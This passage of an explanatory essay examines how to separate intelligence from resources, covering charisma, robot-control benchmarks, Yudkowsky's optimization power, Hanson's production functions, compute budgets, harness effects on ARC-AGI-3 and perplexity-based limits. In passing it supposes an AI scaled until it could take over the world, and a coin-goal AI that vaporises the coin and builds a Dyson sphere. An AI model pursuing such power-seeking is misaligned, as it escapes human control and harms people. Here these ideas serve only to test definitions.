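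A later version, *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says that artificial intelligence means an artificial version of everything that separates human brains from mouse brains, rather than "artificial book smarts". That includes an orator's ability to move a crowd to tears and a soldier's to aim a rifle. The brain also produces the parts of charisma that people don't consciously control.

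One reader of Yudkowsky's original argument asked whether everything the brain does is therefore intelligence. It isn't, since the brain also controls breathing. Comparing humans with mice excludes breathing, which both do, but presumably still counts a love of opera as intelligence. So the kind of work the brain is doing also matters. Charisma has a good claim to count as intelligence, because it involves noticing how listeners feel, predicting how they will react and choosing words accordingly. *Intelligence as privilege escalation* takes an intermediate position, that the cognitive side of charisma is an atypical kind of intelligence and that politicians might therefore be smarter than they seem.

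Yudkowsky made similar remarks about guns and money, which people had to invent, but that is a different argument. A gun is a product of intelligence that does no thinking once it is made, whereas a charismatic speaker's brain is working throughout the speech. Yudkowsky's reasoning therefore supports counting much of charisma as intelligence, but gives no reason to count wealth.

"Charisma" also covers some things that don't come from the speaker's brain. Suppose an unknown speechwriter, a film star and a prime minister all deliver the same text, and the film star gets the loudest applause and the prime minister the most obedience. The choice of words can't explain the difference. Delivery, which is partly a skill, may explain some of it, but looks and status will explain much of the rest. If one of them instead delivers two different texts to similar audiences, any difference in the response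 comes largely from the thinking somebody put into the texts.

Intelligence is sometimes easy to separate from these other advantages in AI systems. In an anonymous written conversation, a model has no face and little status, so if it changes somebody's mind (as experiments on AI persuasion try to measure), it does so mostly through what it writes. If a company gives the same model a warm voice and a trusted brand name, the model may persuade more people without understanding them any better.

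A leader's appeal also depends partly on what the audience wants. *Intelligence as privilege escalation* suggests that voters often have reason to avoid a scheming leader, however clever, because they can more easily check that someone with plain principles will serve their interests. If so, voters may trust the less calculating candidate more, and part of what looks like personal charm is the voters' judgement.

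### One model in several bodies

Strength and skill are hard to separate in people because nobody can put one person's brain into another person's body. Researchers can do something close to that with robots. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, reports a November test in which the firm gave language models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks included carrying a box to a shelf, playing a given melody on a toy piano and moving a chess piece to deliver checkmate. Each model practised every task five times and then attempted it in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

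OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. They all controlled a robot with the same joints, hands and camera, so strength cannot explain the gap. Every model got the robot to its goal on every attempt at the walking task, but none ended an attempt at the laundry task with any laundry in the washing machine.

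In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested models in several bodies, including a simulated humanoid, a robotic arm, and simulated and real four-legged robots. They found that a model's score depended as much on the body and the means of control as on the model. By writing control programs, the better models kept the four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds, about as long as the test required. No model ever got the humanoid up from a collapsed position. The humanoid is harder to control, so a model that does worse with it hasn't become less intelligent.

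Berman and colleagues also gave the models extra time by pausing the simulation while each one worked out its next move. Direct control of a walking robot in real time would take about 83 commands a second, and the models could produce roughly one every three to five seconds. Outside a simulator, a falling robot would keep falling while the model worked, so a slower model would do worse than a faster one with the same judgement.

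The means of control is harder to separate from intelligence than muscle power is. When models moved the robotic arm directly, they completed between 0 and 5.5 per cent of the tasks. They did far better when they supervised a pretrained controller, a separate neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements. Unlike a stronger motor, this controller easily counts as computational in McCarthy's sense, but its skill doesn't obviously belong to the language model supervising it. The combination usually did worse than the controller alone, although the best models reduced performance only slightly, and the strongest ones improved the result on tasks that the controller couldn't do by itself.

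Isola treats the whole robot as a tool that a language model can use, like a calculator or a web search. On that view, the robot's grip and reach are part of what the whole system can do, and the model's intelligence shows in how well it uses them. The view also fits humans fairly well. A weightlifter's muscles are not intelligence, but the timing of a juggler's throws is a better candidate because it comes from the nervous system.

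### The same disputes in psychology

Psychologists have argued about that claim since 1983, when Howard Gardner proposed his theory of multiple intelligences. One of them was *bodily-kinaesthetic* intelligence, the ability to control one's movements and handle objects skilfully, as dancers and surgeons do. Critics replied that abilities like this were talents. Gardner was willing to call them talents if his critics did the same for language and logic. He objected that the word "intelligence" gave some abilities a higher standing than others.

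Legg and Hutter's collection includes Gardner's definition of an intelligence as the ability to solve problems or create products that a culture values. Read literally, this has the same gap as the goal-achievement definition, because a rich person can create many valued products. But Gardner applied further criteria, such as whether brain damage can destroy an ability while leaving others intact. These exclude wealth, because no brain injury takes away a person's money and leaves everything else unchanged.

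The argument over emotional intelligence is more relevant to charisma. Peter Salovey and John Mayer, who introduced the concept to academic psychology in 1990, defined it as the ability to notice feelings in oneself and others, tell them apart and use that information in thinking and acting. Daniel Goleman's 1995 bestseller and other popular accounts added qualities such as optimism and persistence. Mayer and Salovey objected to mixing abilities with personality traits. A tester can mark whether someone correctly names the emotion a face shows, but there is no correct level of optimism.

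Jonathan Baron saw less reason to exclude such traits. In *Individual Mental Abilities vs. the World's Problems* (2018), he recalled defining intelligence in his 1985 book as, roughly, a set of potentially general traits, each of which would help people achieve their rational goals, whatever those were. This resembles Legg and Hutter's definition, but it refers to traits of a person's thinking, so money doesn't qualify. It does include *dispositions* (how people tend to think) as well as *capacities* (what they are able to do). Baron pointed out that perseverance and open-mindedness affect almost everything people do with their intelligence, and that ordinary intelligence tests aren't designed to remove their influence.

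He supported this with an experiment by David Perkins and colleagues, who asked students to write down their thoughts on open questions, such as whether more money for public schools would significantly improve teaching and learning. Most students gave more arguments for their own side than for the other. When the researchers asked them to try harder on both sides, they thought of very few new arguments for their own view and many for the opposite one. This suggests they could have found those arguments earlier but hadn't looked for them. A student who habitually looks for opposing arguments will often reach better conclusions than one who doesn't, even if their memory and mental speed are the same.

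Aird would put willpower under power because it helps an actor carry out its plans, though he thought it could also belong under benevolence. Baron puts perseverance under intelligence. They seem to have different situations in mind. Someone who keeps looking for a flaw in a plan uses perseverance to choose better, while someone who keeps marching through the rain uses it to carry the plan out. Aird's distinction can separate these two uses, but it can't place the trait as a whole under either intelligence or power.

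### When tools become part of the mind

All these ways of separating intelligence from other assets assume that we know where an agent's mind ends. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that it can extend beyond the body. In their best-known example, two people want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers said that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so the address in it was already one of his beliefs before he looked it up. They required more than ownership, and the notebook qualifies because Otto always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts its contents without checking.

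Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected that a close connection to a mental process doesn't make something part of that process. Baron's view of aids like Otto's notebook is more modest than Clark and Chalmers's. He wrote that intelligent thinking can work well even when the thinker has to use pencil and paper in place of a powerful memory, or rely on other people's expertise. On this account, Otto's intelligence shows in how he uses the notebook, and the notebook makes up for something he lacks.

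Some AI systems now work much like Otto. In the humanoid test by Artificial Analysis, each model wrote notes and code for itself during practice, and every scored attempt was a fresh run that started with a copy of those files. Practice made the system more skilled if the files count as part of it; otherwise, the system stayed the same and gained the equivalent of Otto's notebook. The distinction affects how easily skill can pass between systems, since anyone could give a second model the same files.

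Clark and Chalmers went beyond notebooks and suggested that a secretary, an accountant or a collaborator might hold some of a person's beliefs, if the person relied on them in the right way. A rich person can pay for all three, so on this view wealth can buy additions to a mind. But unspent money doesn't store information or do any reasoning. Similarly, a well-placed friend who helps work out a plan might, on this view, be part of the thinking, but a friend who only signs the permit is not.

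## Should intelligence be measured as achievement divided by resources used?

A researcher could count everything an agent achieves and then correct for the resources it used, instead of deciding which of its assets belong to its mind. Muehlhauser took this approach in his answer to the ten-billion-dollar gift, and it goes back to a proposal Yudkowsky made in 2008. The correction stops a fortune from counting as intelligence. But dividing achievement by resources also gives misleading results, and Yudkowsky soon fell back on a more modest rule, that a more intelligent system gets better results from the same resources.

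### Counting achievement in bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, started from the fact that nearly all ways of arranging things are useless. A Toyota Corolla contains roughly 10^29 atoms, and only a minute fraction of their possible arrangements would make a vehicle of any kind, so the car's designers hit a very small target. He called the ability to hit such targets *optimization power* and measured it by their size. List all the possible outcomes, rank them by the agent's preferences, and find the fraction that are at least as good as the one the agent got. Then

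**optimization power in bits = log₂(1 / fraction of outcomes at least as good)**

In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, an agent gets the second best of eight outcomes. A quarter of the possible outcomes are at least that good, so the result counts as 2 bits of optimisation. Each further bit halves that share, so a one-in-a-million result counts as about 20 bits. The ranking uses the agent's own preferences, so researchers can use the same unit for agents that want different things.

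The number depends on how someone lists the outcomes. If we split the six worse outcomes in the example into 62 finer ones, the same result becomes the second best of 64, worth 5 bits, though the agent has done nothing different. *How to measure optimisation power* raises a related doubt about calling a result one in a million, because it is unclear what a million random tries would consist of.

Bits don't measure difficulty in the everyday sense either. One reader of Yudkowsky's proposal gave the example of writing 10 million ones and zeros so that no two adjacent digits are the same. Only two strings qualify, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits, yet a few lines of code can do it. Writing 10 million bits that play as a pleasant song counts as fewer bits, because far more strings qualify, but it seems much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because people see the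 right program at once. Someone who tried random strings and learned only whether each one passed would find a pleasant song sooner.

Money can raise optimization power as easily as thought can. When Yudkowsky returned to the subject that October in *Measuring Optimization Power*, one of the first commenters said that nothing yet distinguished it from wealth and power, which also let people reach unlikely goals. Suppose a buyer ranks all 1,024 houses in a town and can afford only the 256th best, which scores 2 bits of optimization power. If somebody then gives her a billion dollars, she can buy the best house, which scores 10 bits, without being any more intelligent than before.

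Another reader answered that wealth is just a way of outsourcing intelligence, since anyone who buys an iPhone is using the work of clever engineers. That is a fair description of buying a phone, but it fits buying the house less well, because much of the price may be for the land.

### Dividing by what was used

Yudkowsky proposed dividing optimization power by the resources used. "Intelligence, in other words, is efficient optimization," he wrote in *Optimization*. He had evolution and computers in mind more than money. Natural selection made the butterfly, which no engineer could build, but it needed millions of species and an immense amount of time. Human engineers use far less time and material and are catching up fast, so he called evolution stupid by human standards.

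He had also heard a senior AI researcher suggest measuring a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory input. This reminded him of the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that people who count lines of code should count them as lines spent, not lines produced. Memory and processors are likewise resources a system uses.

In the house example, suppose the first house costs $200,000 and the second $2 million. The buyer's score fell from 1 bit per $100,000 before the gift to half a bit per $100,000 after it. If she had bought the cheaper house and left the rest of the money in the bank, her score would have stayed the same, because achievement is divided only by the money she spent.

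Yudkowsky's full definition of intelligence was *efficient cross-domain optimization*, and *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) explains what each word adds. Deep Blue had optimization power, but only at chess. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but human engineers are "cross-domain" because they can study both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Natural selection also works across many domains, but human engineering is faster and needs less computation, which is why the definition includes "efficient".

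MIRI took this ratio as its working definition of intelligence. Muehlhauser argued that if two agents are equally able to get what they want, but one needs far more resources, the other seems to be acting more intelligently. He admitted that the definition was still imprecise, and suggested deciding in advance which goals and environments count, then applying a penalty for resource use. He thought doing science should count for more than painting abstract art, and success in our solar system for more than success inside a black hole.

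Anyone using the definition also has to decide which resources to count. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He now has far more optimization power than Einstein, because he can think of an action that would never occur to Einstein. If the money he spends counts as a resource, his score may be low. But Yudkowsky's 2013 version refers to *computational* efficiency, and remembering a password takes almost no computation, so the village idiot would score higher than Einstein. The measure therefore has to include money to answer the billion-dollar objection, and it then needs some way of adding dollars to hours and computer operations.

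Dividing by resources doesn't solve the opposite problem, where an agent has too few means. Another reader described a vastly intelligent AI connected to sensors and a power supply but to nothing through which it could affect the world. This AI achieves nothing, so it would score zero however few resources it used.

### Where the ratio goes wrong

Yudkowsky himself gave one counterexample. Two minds with the same preferences work on the same kind of problem. One achieves 40 bits of optimization with a trillion computer operations, and the other achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but he thought the second was probably much better designed.

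A comparison with blind guessing supports him. If testing one possibility took a single operation, a random guesser with the first mind's budget could test a trillion possibilities, and the best would typically score about 40 bits. So the first mind would have done no better than chance. Two trillion guesses would typically yield about 41 bits, but the second mind achieved 80. Matching that by guessing would take around 10^24 tries, about 600 billion times the second mind's budget. Real minds need many operations to consider one possibility, so the first mind may be more skilled than this comparison suggests, but minds with equal ratios can clearly differ hugely in skill.

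Another reader objected that the ratio can fall while a system becomes more dangerous. Suppose developers can double an AI system's optimization power by tripling its resources. Each time they do this, its measured intelligence falls by a third. After ten rounds, the system has 1,024 times its original power and might be able to take over the world. But it also has 59,049 times its original resources, so its score is less than 2 per cent of what it was.

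One defender of the ratio replied that no sensible agent would scale so badly, because with three times the resources it could at least do what it was already doing three times over. This is true for separate problems, since three independent results worth 20 bits each are worth 60 bits together, but not for a single hard problem, where a blind guesser who triples the number of guesses gains only about 1.6 bits. The objector answered that AI algorithms typically gain less than proportionally from extra resources, and that in many cases mathematicians have proved that no improvement can change this. Similarly, Yudkowsky notes that giving a fixed chess program exponentially more computing power increases its search depth, and apparently its playing strength, only linearly.

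The same objector pointed out that a mouse can do much more than an ant but has a vastly larger brain, so dividing achievement by resources might make the ant more intelligent. That conflicts with how people ordinarily use the word "intelligent". If a supercomputer reasoned like a nine-year-old, and a phone with a thousandth of the resources reasoned like an eight-year-old, nobody would call the phone more intelligent, though many people would admire its engineering.

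An agent may also have no reason to care about the ratio. A reader of *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky's reply to an economist's criticism of his proposal, argued that resources matter because an agent could have used them for something else. An agent pursuing its ultimate goal has nothing else to use them for. For example, a doctor with one patient and a cupboard full of medicine that will expire tonight has no reason to save any of it, and saving half would not make her more intelligent.

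### Hanson's production function

The economist Robin Hanson argued that "dividing by the resources used" makes little sense. He recommended a *production function*, which economists use to describe how a system's output on a task depends on its inputs and features. After this exchange, Hanson and Yudkowsky began a longer debate about the growth of AI in November 2008, which they later published as a book.

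Suppose two AI systems each have an output that depends on a single resource, *r*, such as money or computing time. System A produces 10 × √r, and system B produces 2 × r^0.75.

| Resources (r) | Output of A | Output of B | A's output per unit | B's output per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 63 | 1.0 | 0.63 |
| 625 | 250 | 250 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The ratio depends partly on the tester's budget. If a tester gives A 100 units and then 10,000, its ratio falls from 1 to 0.1, although A has not changed, since the same formula describes it in both tests. Its ratio would be highest with a budget of one unit, on which it yields 10.

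Which system is better also depends on the budget. A does more with a budget below 625 units and B does more with a larger one, so A is the better choice for a company with little money and B for a government that expects to spend heavily. If each system had only a single score, the ranking would be wrong for at least one of these buyers.

A production function answers the billion-dollar objection more clearly than the ratio does. A gift of money moves an agent along its curve, from 100 units to 10,000, while improving how the agent works gives it a different curve. One reader of the 2008 posts described intelligence similarly, as whatever improves the conversion of resources into optimization power. He added that giving him so much money that he could barely use any more would not make him stupider.

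Hanson also proposed using *partial derivatives*, the rate at which output rises when one input increases and everything else stays the same. At 10,000 units, one more unit adds about 0.05 to A's output and 0.15 to B's. Yudkowsky objected that this still divides a little extra output by a little extra resource, and he doubted that it was any less naive. But it answers the narrower question of how much output the next unit will add at a given budget, and the full curve still covers other budgets.

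Hanson admitted that the hard part was deciding which tasks and inputs to group together, and which of a system's features to count as its intelligence. Researchers have studied how people's output varies with IQ, both in ordinary conditions and when other inputs vary a great deal. He found even that difficult, and was unsure how to extend it to arbitrary systems on a very wide range of tasks. The table, for instance, depends on a prior decision that the formula belongs to the system and *r* does not. Legg and Hutter's agent had the same boundary problem.

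### Prices and the retreat to a ranking

Real systems use many resources at once, and economists would normally add these up by their market prices. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky gave two reasons why this would not work for minds. The first is that a second copy of a file, unlike a second ton of coal or wheat, adds almost nothing to the value of the first, so every worthwhile piece of information is unique. He asked how much of a resource he would have used if he drew on a thousand memories to write an essay.

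The second reason is that prices reflect other people's judgements. If a society's hedge funds are foolish, its prices will be wrong, and so will any measure of intelligence based on them. Prices can't be used to measure the intelligence of a whole economy, because the economy sets them. Research on what a higher IQ is worth in wages compares humans only with one another, so we can't learn much from it about minds unlike ours. Yudkowsky gave the example of a chimpanzee, asking how much anyone would pay it to run a hedge fund.

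He also considered measuring resources by how much the mind itself values them. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that a rational AI would balance its resources so that it could gain nothing by moving a unit of computing power from one task to another. That gives the AI something like an internal currency. But an outside observer can't rely on the AI's valuations. If an AI would rather have two units of processing power than one unit of memory, it may simply be bad at using one of the two, and a well-run mind might value them differently.

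Yudkowsky then conceded that his division was "handwaving", a way of telling people to pay attention to resources. He said he might have to settle for a *partial ordering*, a ranking in which some pairs can't be compared. One system ranks above another if it performs better with the same resources. By this standard, he still ranked human engineers above natural selection, because they would produce far better designs given the same 3.85 billion years and the same number of experiments.

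If we add to the example a system C that yields 12 × √r, it does 20 per cent better than A on every budget, so it ranks above A. But C beats B only below 1,296 units, so the order of B and C depends on the budget, as does the order of A and B. One reader suggested treating the ability to use extra resources as a separate dimension of intelligence, on which B would come first. That seems more informative than ranking all three systems in a single list.

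The partial ordering needs no prices, because the tester can give both systems the same amount of each resource separately. It also deals simply with the billion dollars. To find out whether someone is cleverer than her rich neighbour, we can give them the same money and see what each does with it. The practical difficulty is that the test has to cover many budgets and tasks, and often neither side will win on all of them.

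### Dividing by computation or by experience

Two later definitions keep a form of division but are more specific about what to divide by. In *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010), Ben Goertzel defined what he called *efficient pragmatic general intelligence*. It resembles Legg and Hutter's sum over environments, with two changes. The weights reflect which environments and goals matter for the purpose at hand, and the measure divides an agent's performance by the computational effort it spent. In simplified form,

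**score = Σ (weight of environment and goal) × (performance / computation used)**

Neither Legg and Hutter's formula nor Goertzel's measure counts money a system has in the bank. Only Goertzel's adjusts for money already spent on processors, because the extra computation lowers the score unless performance rises at least as fast. AIXI would need unlimited computation, so it scores zero.

Dividing achievement by resources can still make the same program count as less intelligent when it uses more computation to give much better answers. If a program scores 0.5 on a task with 10 units of computation and 0.9 with 100, its efficiency falls from 0.05 to 0.009.

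The AI researcher François Chollet chose different things to divide by. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is a poor sign of intelligence because developers can "buy" it, by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying unlimited training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For each task, roughly,

**efficiency = difficulty of generalising / (built-in knowledge + experience)**

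and the full measure averages this over many tasks. The top line is larger when the task demands more than repeating what the system met in training.

Suppose two programs learn an unfamiliar card game to the same standard. The difficulty is 12 for both, and both start with 10 units of built-in knowledge, but one needs 20 units of experience and the other needs 110. Dividing difficulty by the sum of knowledge and experience gives scores of 12/30, or 0.4, and 12/120, or 0.1. The second program plays as well as the first by the end, but it learned less from each game.

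Chollet's formula does not include money. Spending on practice games still counts against a program, because the games are experience, but spending on processors so that it can study the same 20 units for longer does not. Chollet recognised that people with other purposes might want to measure how efficiently a program uses computation, time or energy, and some benchmarks now report the cost of each answer beside the score.

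His choice of what to divide by suits a researcher who wants to know how a system will cope with something new, but it is less suitable for an employer. A patient is better off with an experienced surgeon than with a gifted student, even though the surgeon may have needed more practice to reach a given standard.

### Efficient systems and powerful ones

All these measures leave out how much a system can bring about. When system A's budget rises from 100 units to 10,000, its ratio falls to a tenth, but its output rises tenfold, and its competitors will care about the output. A partial ordering compares systems on equal budgets, which rivals rarely have. A production function comes closest, since it gives the output for any given budget, but it doesn't include the system's actual budget, which is a fact about its circumstances.

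Yudkowsky recommended using optimization power, without dividing it by resources, to discuss raw impact. He accepted that when two equally intelligent sides compete, the richer one usually wins. In *Optimization* he wrote that a discussion of AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale needs only the idea of a powerful optimization process. By 2013 he doubted that his definition of intelligence was well suited to studying an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems design ever better AI systems, because there are few direct historical observations of how narrow a target somebody hit. He thought it hardly mattered whether people called something intelligent if it could build a Dyson sphere, a vast structure that collects a star's energy.

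Even without dividing by resources used, optimization power measures only outcomes the agent cares about. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin not land heads on its next toss. Half of the possible results satisfy this goal, so the AI can never exert more than about 1 bit of optimization power. It would get the same 1 bit if it vaporised the coin and then built a Dyson sphere to power an endless search for evidence that the coin had survived.

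## Is computing power a resource or part of an AI system's intelligence?

Goertzel's measure treats computation as a resource that a system uses. That works fairly well for people, because nobody can buy a bigger brain, fit a month of thinking into an afternoon or work in many places at once. The owner of an AI model can buy something close to all of these by paying for the training that produces the model, longer reasoning on each problem and more copies working in parallel. Training changes the model itself, while longer reasoning and extra copies only change how much computing it uses.

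### What the money changes

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, a program adjusts the model's weights until it predicts the next piece of text in a very large collection well. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as coding problems, and the program adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. A developer that runs out of money after training still has the better model. Money spent on training can therefore raise intelligence much as money spent on schooling can, except that the developer can copy the trained model.

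The amount spent on training is a poor guide to a model's quality. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in what models can do. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report by 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said on X that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations each to train, and that people often overestimate the figure. Kaplan nevertheless called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

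Longer reasoning, by contrast, uses more inference compute without changing the model's weights. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer, and companies let customers choose how much reasoning a model does. Afterwards the model is no better at the next problem, unless somebody saves the steps for it to use again or trains it on them. Running more copies doesn't change the weights either. It helps most when people can divide a job into separate parts or easily recognise a right answer among many wrong ones.

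One way to distinguish a change in a model from a change in its computing budget is to check what remains after the computation ends. Training leaves the owner with new weights, while a long answer or a day of parallel work leaves only the output. But weights can't solve anything until a computer runs them, so every test of a model requires some computing budget, and the choice of budget affects the score.

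### How a budget changes the ranking

Artificial Analysis, the firm that ran the humanoid test, also combines many benchmarks into an Intelligence Index and publishes what each model costs per task. The table uses its figures for four OpenAI models at maximum effort, from *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). The last column is $1,000 divided by the cost per task.

| Model | Index score compared with GPT-6 Astra | Cost per task | Tasks for $1,000 |
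|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | – | $3.26 | 307 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 point lower | $0.72 | 1,389 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 5 points lower | $1.05 | 952 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 points lower | $1.99 | 503 |

GPT-6 Astra ranks first if cost doesn't matter, but GPT-6.1 Sol ranks first with a limit of 72 cents per task. A lower effort setting would make Astra cheaper, but Artificial Analysis found that no model reached any of GPT-6.1 Sol's scores at a lower cost, so Astra would have to score lower at that price. Astra's one-point lead on the index is small compared with GPT-6.1 Sol's ability to do four and a half times as many tasks for the same money.

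Each model also has several scores, one for each effort level. All of GPT-6.1 Sol's effort levels were on the *Pareto frontier*, which means that nobody could get a higher score without paying more. Each more expensive setting therefore scored higher than the cheaper ones, although the model's weights were the same. Published rankings tend to use the top setting. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that in November GPT-6.2 Astra moved ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in a comparison at top effort, and that GPT-6.2 Sol matched the older GPT-6 Astra at about 15 per cent of its cost per task.

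Costs in dollars partly reflect the seller's prices. GPT-6 Astra, released in early September, scored 61 on the index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. It used fewer *tokens*, the short pieces of text that models read and write, but OpenAI charged two and a half times as much for each one. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra cost more to run despite using fewer tokens. Yudkowsky's objection to using market prices in a measure of intelligence applies here too, since OpenAI could have reversed the dollar comparison by changing its prices.

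Astra did better in the same comparison on coding. The firm's Coding Agent Index tests models inside programs that let them edit and run code. Astra scored 67, about the same as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at less than half the cost per task.

A model's measured cost and its ranking against other models also depend on the choice of tasks. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* gives a cost of $1.67 per task on an earlier version of the Intelligence Index, where Astra tied with GPT-5.6 Sol. By the end of September, on a different mix of tasks, Astra cost $3.26 per task and led Sol by six points.

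### Moves, dollars and the software around a model

The ARC Prize Foundation runs benchmarks that Chollet devised. It regards efficiency as part of intelligence, so its *Leaderboard* plots each system's score against its cost per task.

Its newest benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, also measures efficiency in moves. A system plays unfamiliar games on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares without being told the rules or the goal. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the score compares the number of moves the system makes on each level with the number people make when they first see the game. A system gets 100 per cent if it finishes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

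Counting moves measures how much experience a system needs, which is what Chollet wanted to know. But like Legg and Hutter's formula, the count ignores any thinking between moves, so only the cost per task reflects how much reasoning the system did.

The software around the model, which researchers call a *harness*, has an even larger effect. It passes the model its observations, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember. By July 2026, the highest score ARC Prize had verified on the semi-private games was only 7.78 per cent, by GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company tripled this model's scores by keeping its earlier reasoning available and turning on *compaction*, which condenses old material so the model can continue for longer. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels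 of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

GPT-6 Astra's scores show the same effect. It scored 62.7 per cent for $26,000 with the foundation's own harness, which lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With OpenAI's harness it scored 99.9 per cent, and OpenAI featured that number in its announcement, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%*. Both the model and the harness contributed, and neither score shows by itself how much each did. A headline on the news site The Next Web went too far in crediting the harness and not the model, because a harness can't play without a model.

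Zeng and colleagues built a harness called Schema, which has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game and then use it to plan. GPT-5.6 scored 95.35 per cent on the public games with Schema and no change to its weights. GPT-5.6 Sol had previously scored 13.33 per cent. Part of the gain came from extra computation. If the first attempt at a game scored below 80, the researchers ran it again at a higher effort setting and kept the better score. Schema did about as well with Claude models, so its developers can reuse it with different models.

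Competitions can limit what money buys. In the ARC Prize 2026 contest, whose results were announced in December, all the winning programs could run offline, so they didn't depend on a company's largest model in a data centre. The team Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 part with 72.56 per cent, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). This shows that a system can score well on ARC-AGI-3 without a very large model. It doesn't show that the winner would beat GPT-6 Astra on equal terms, because the contest and the leaderboard use different conditions.

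### Who found the enzymes?

In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system did, according to the CNN article *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

The search took about 20,000 agent-hours, or two years and three months for a single copy. If each agent searched independently and had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the system in 21 hours, the chance that at least one of 950 agents succeeded would be about 61 per cent. A better model, with twice the chance per agent, would need only about 475 copies for the same odds. Someone who saw only the discovery couldn't tell whether it came from a better model or from more copies.

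Real agents don't search independently. Copies of one model probably overlook many of the same things, which makes extra copies less useful, although dividing up the databases between them offsets this to some degree. If the work divides perfectly, a laboratory that can afford only ten agents could do the same search in 83 days. The larger budget then only makes the search faster, and the smaller laboratory can still make the discovery if nobody else makes it first. Running 900 copies wouldn't speed up a long proof in which each step depends on the one before, because the copies couldn't work on different steps at the same time.

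The result measures what Claude can do with 950 copies, 21 hours, databases that other people built and a question that somebody chose, not what one copy can do on its own. How much people contributed is also in dispute. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the result was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying, but thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't read them.

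To measure how much each factor contributed, researchers would have to repeat the search with fewer copies, a weaker model or less human guidance, changing one at a time. Anthropic can still fairly call the discovery a capability of its whole system, as long as it states the conditions.

### A yardstick for the model alone

A measure of the weights alone gives 950 copies of a model the same score as one. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed such a measure as a way for AI companies to agree on limits. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argued that most AI methods use intelligence that comes from pretraining, and that companies should therefore track how well their models predict text.

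The measure is called *perplexity*, and testers apply it to a *base model*, which has been through pretraining but not reinforcement learning. For each token in a text it hasn't seen, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. Then

**log-perplexity = average of −log(probability the model gave to the actual next token)**

Lower perplexity means better prediction. If a model always gives the right token a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it were picking at random from four equally likely options. Researchers call log-perplexity the *pretraining loss*.

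OpenAI tested 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Cotra and Denain calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since been falling about seven times faster.

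Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea a week after Pachocki's article. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The proposal describes perplexity as the "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be or who would check.

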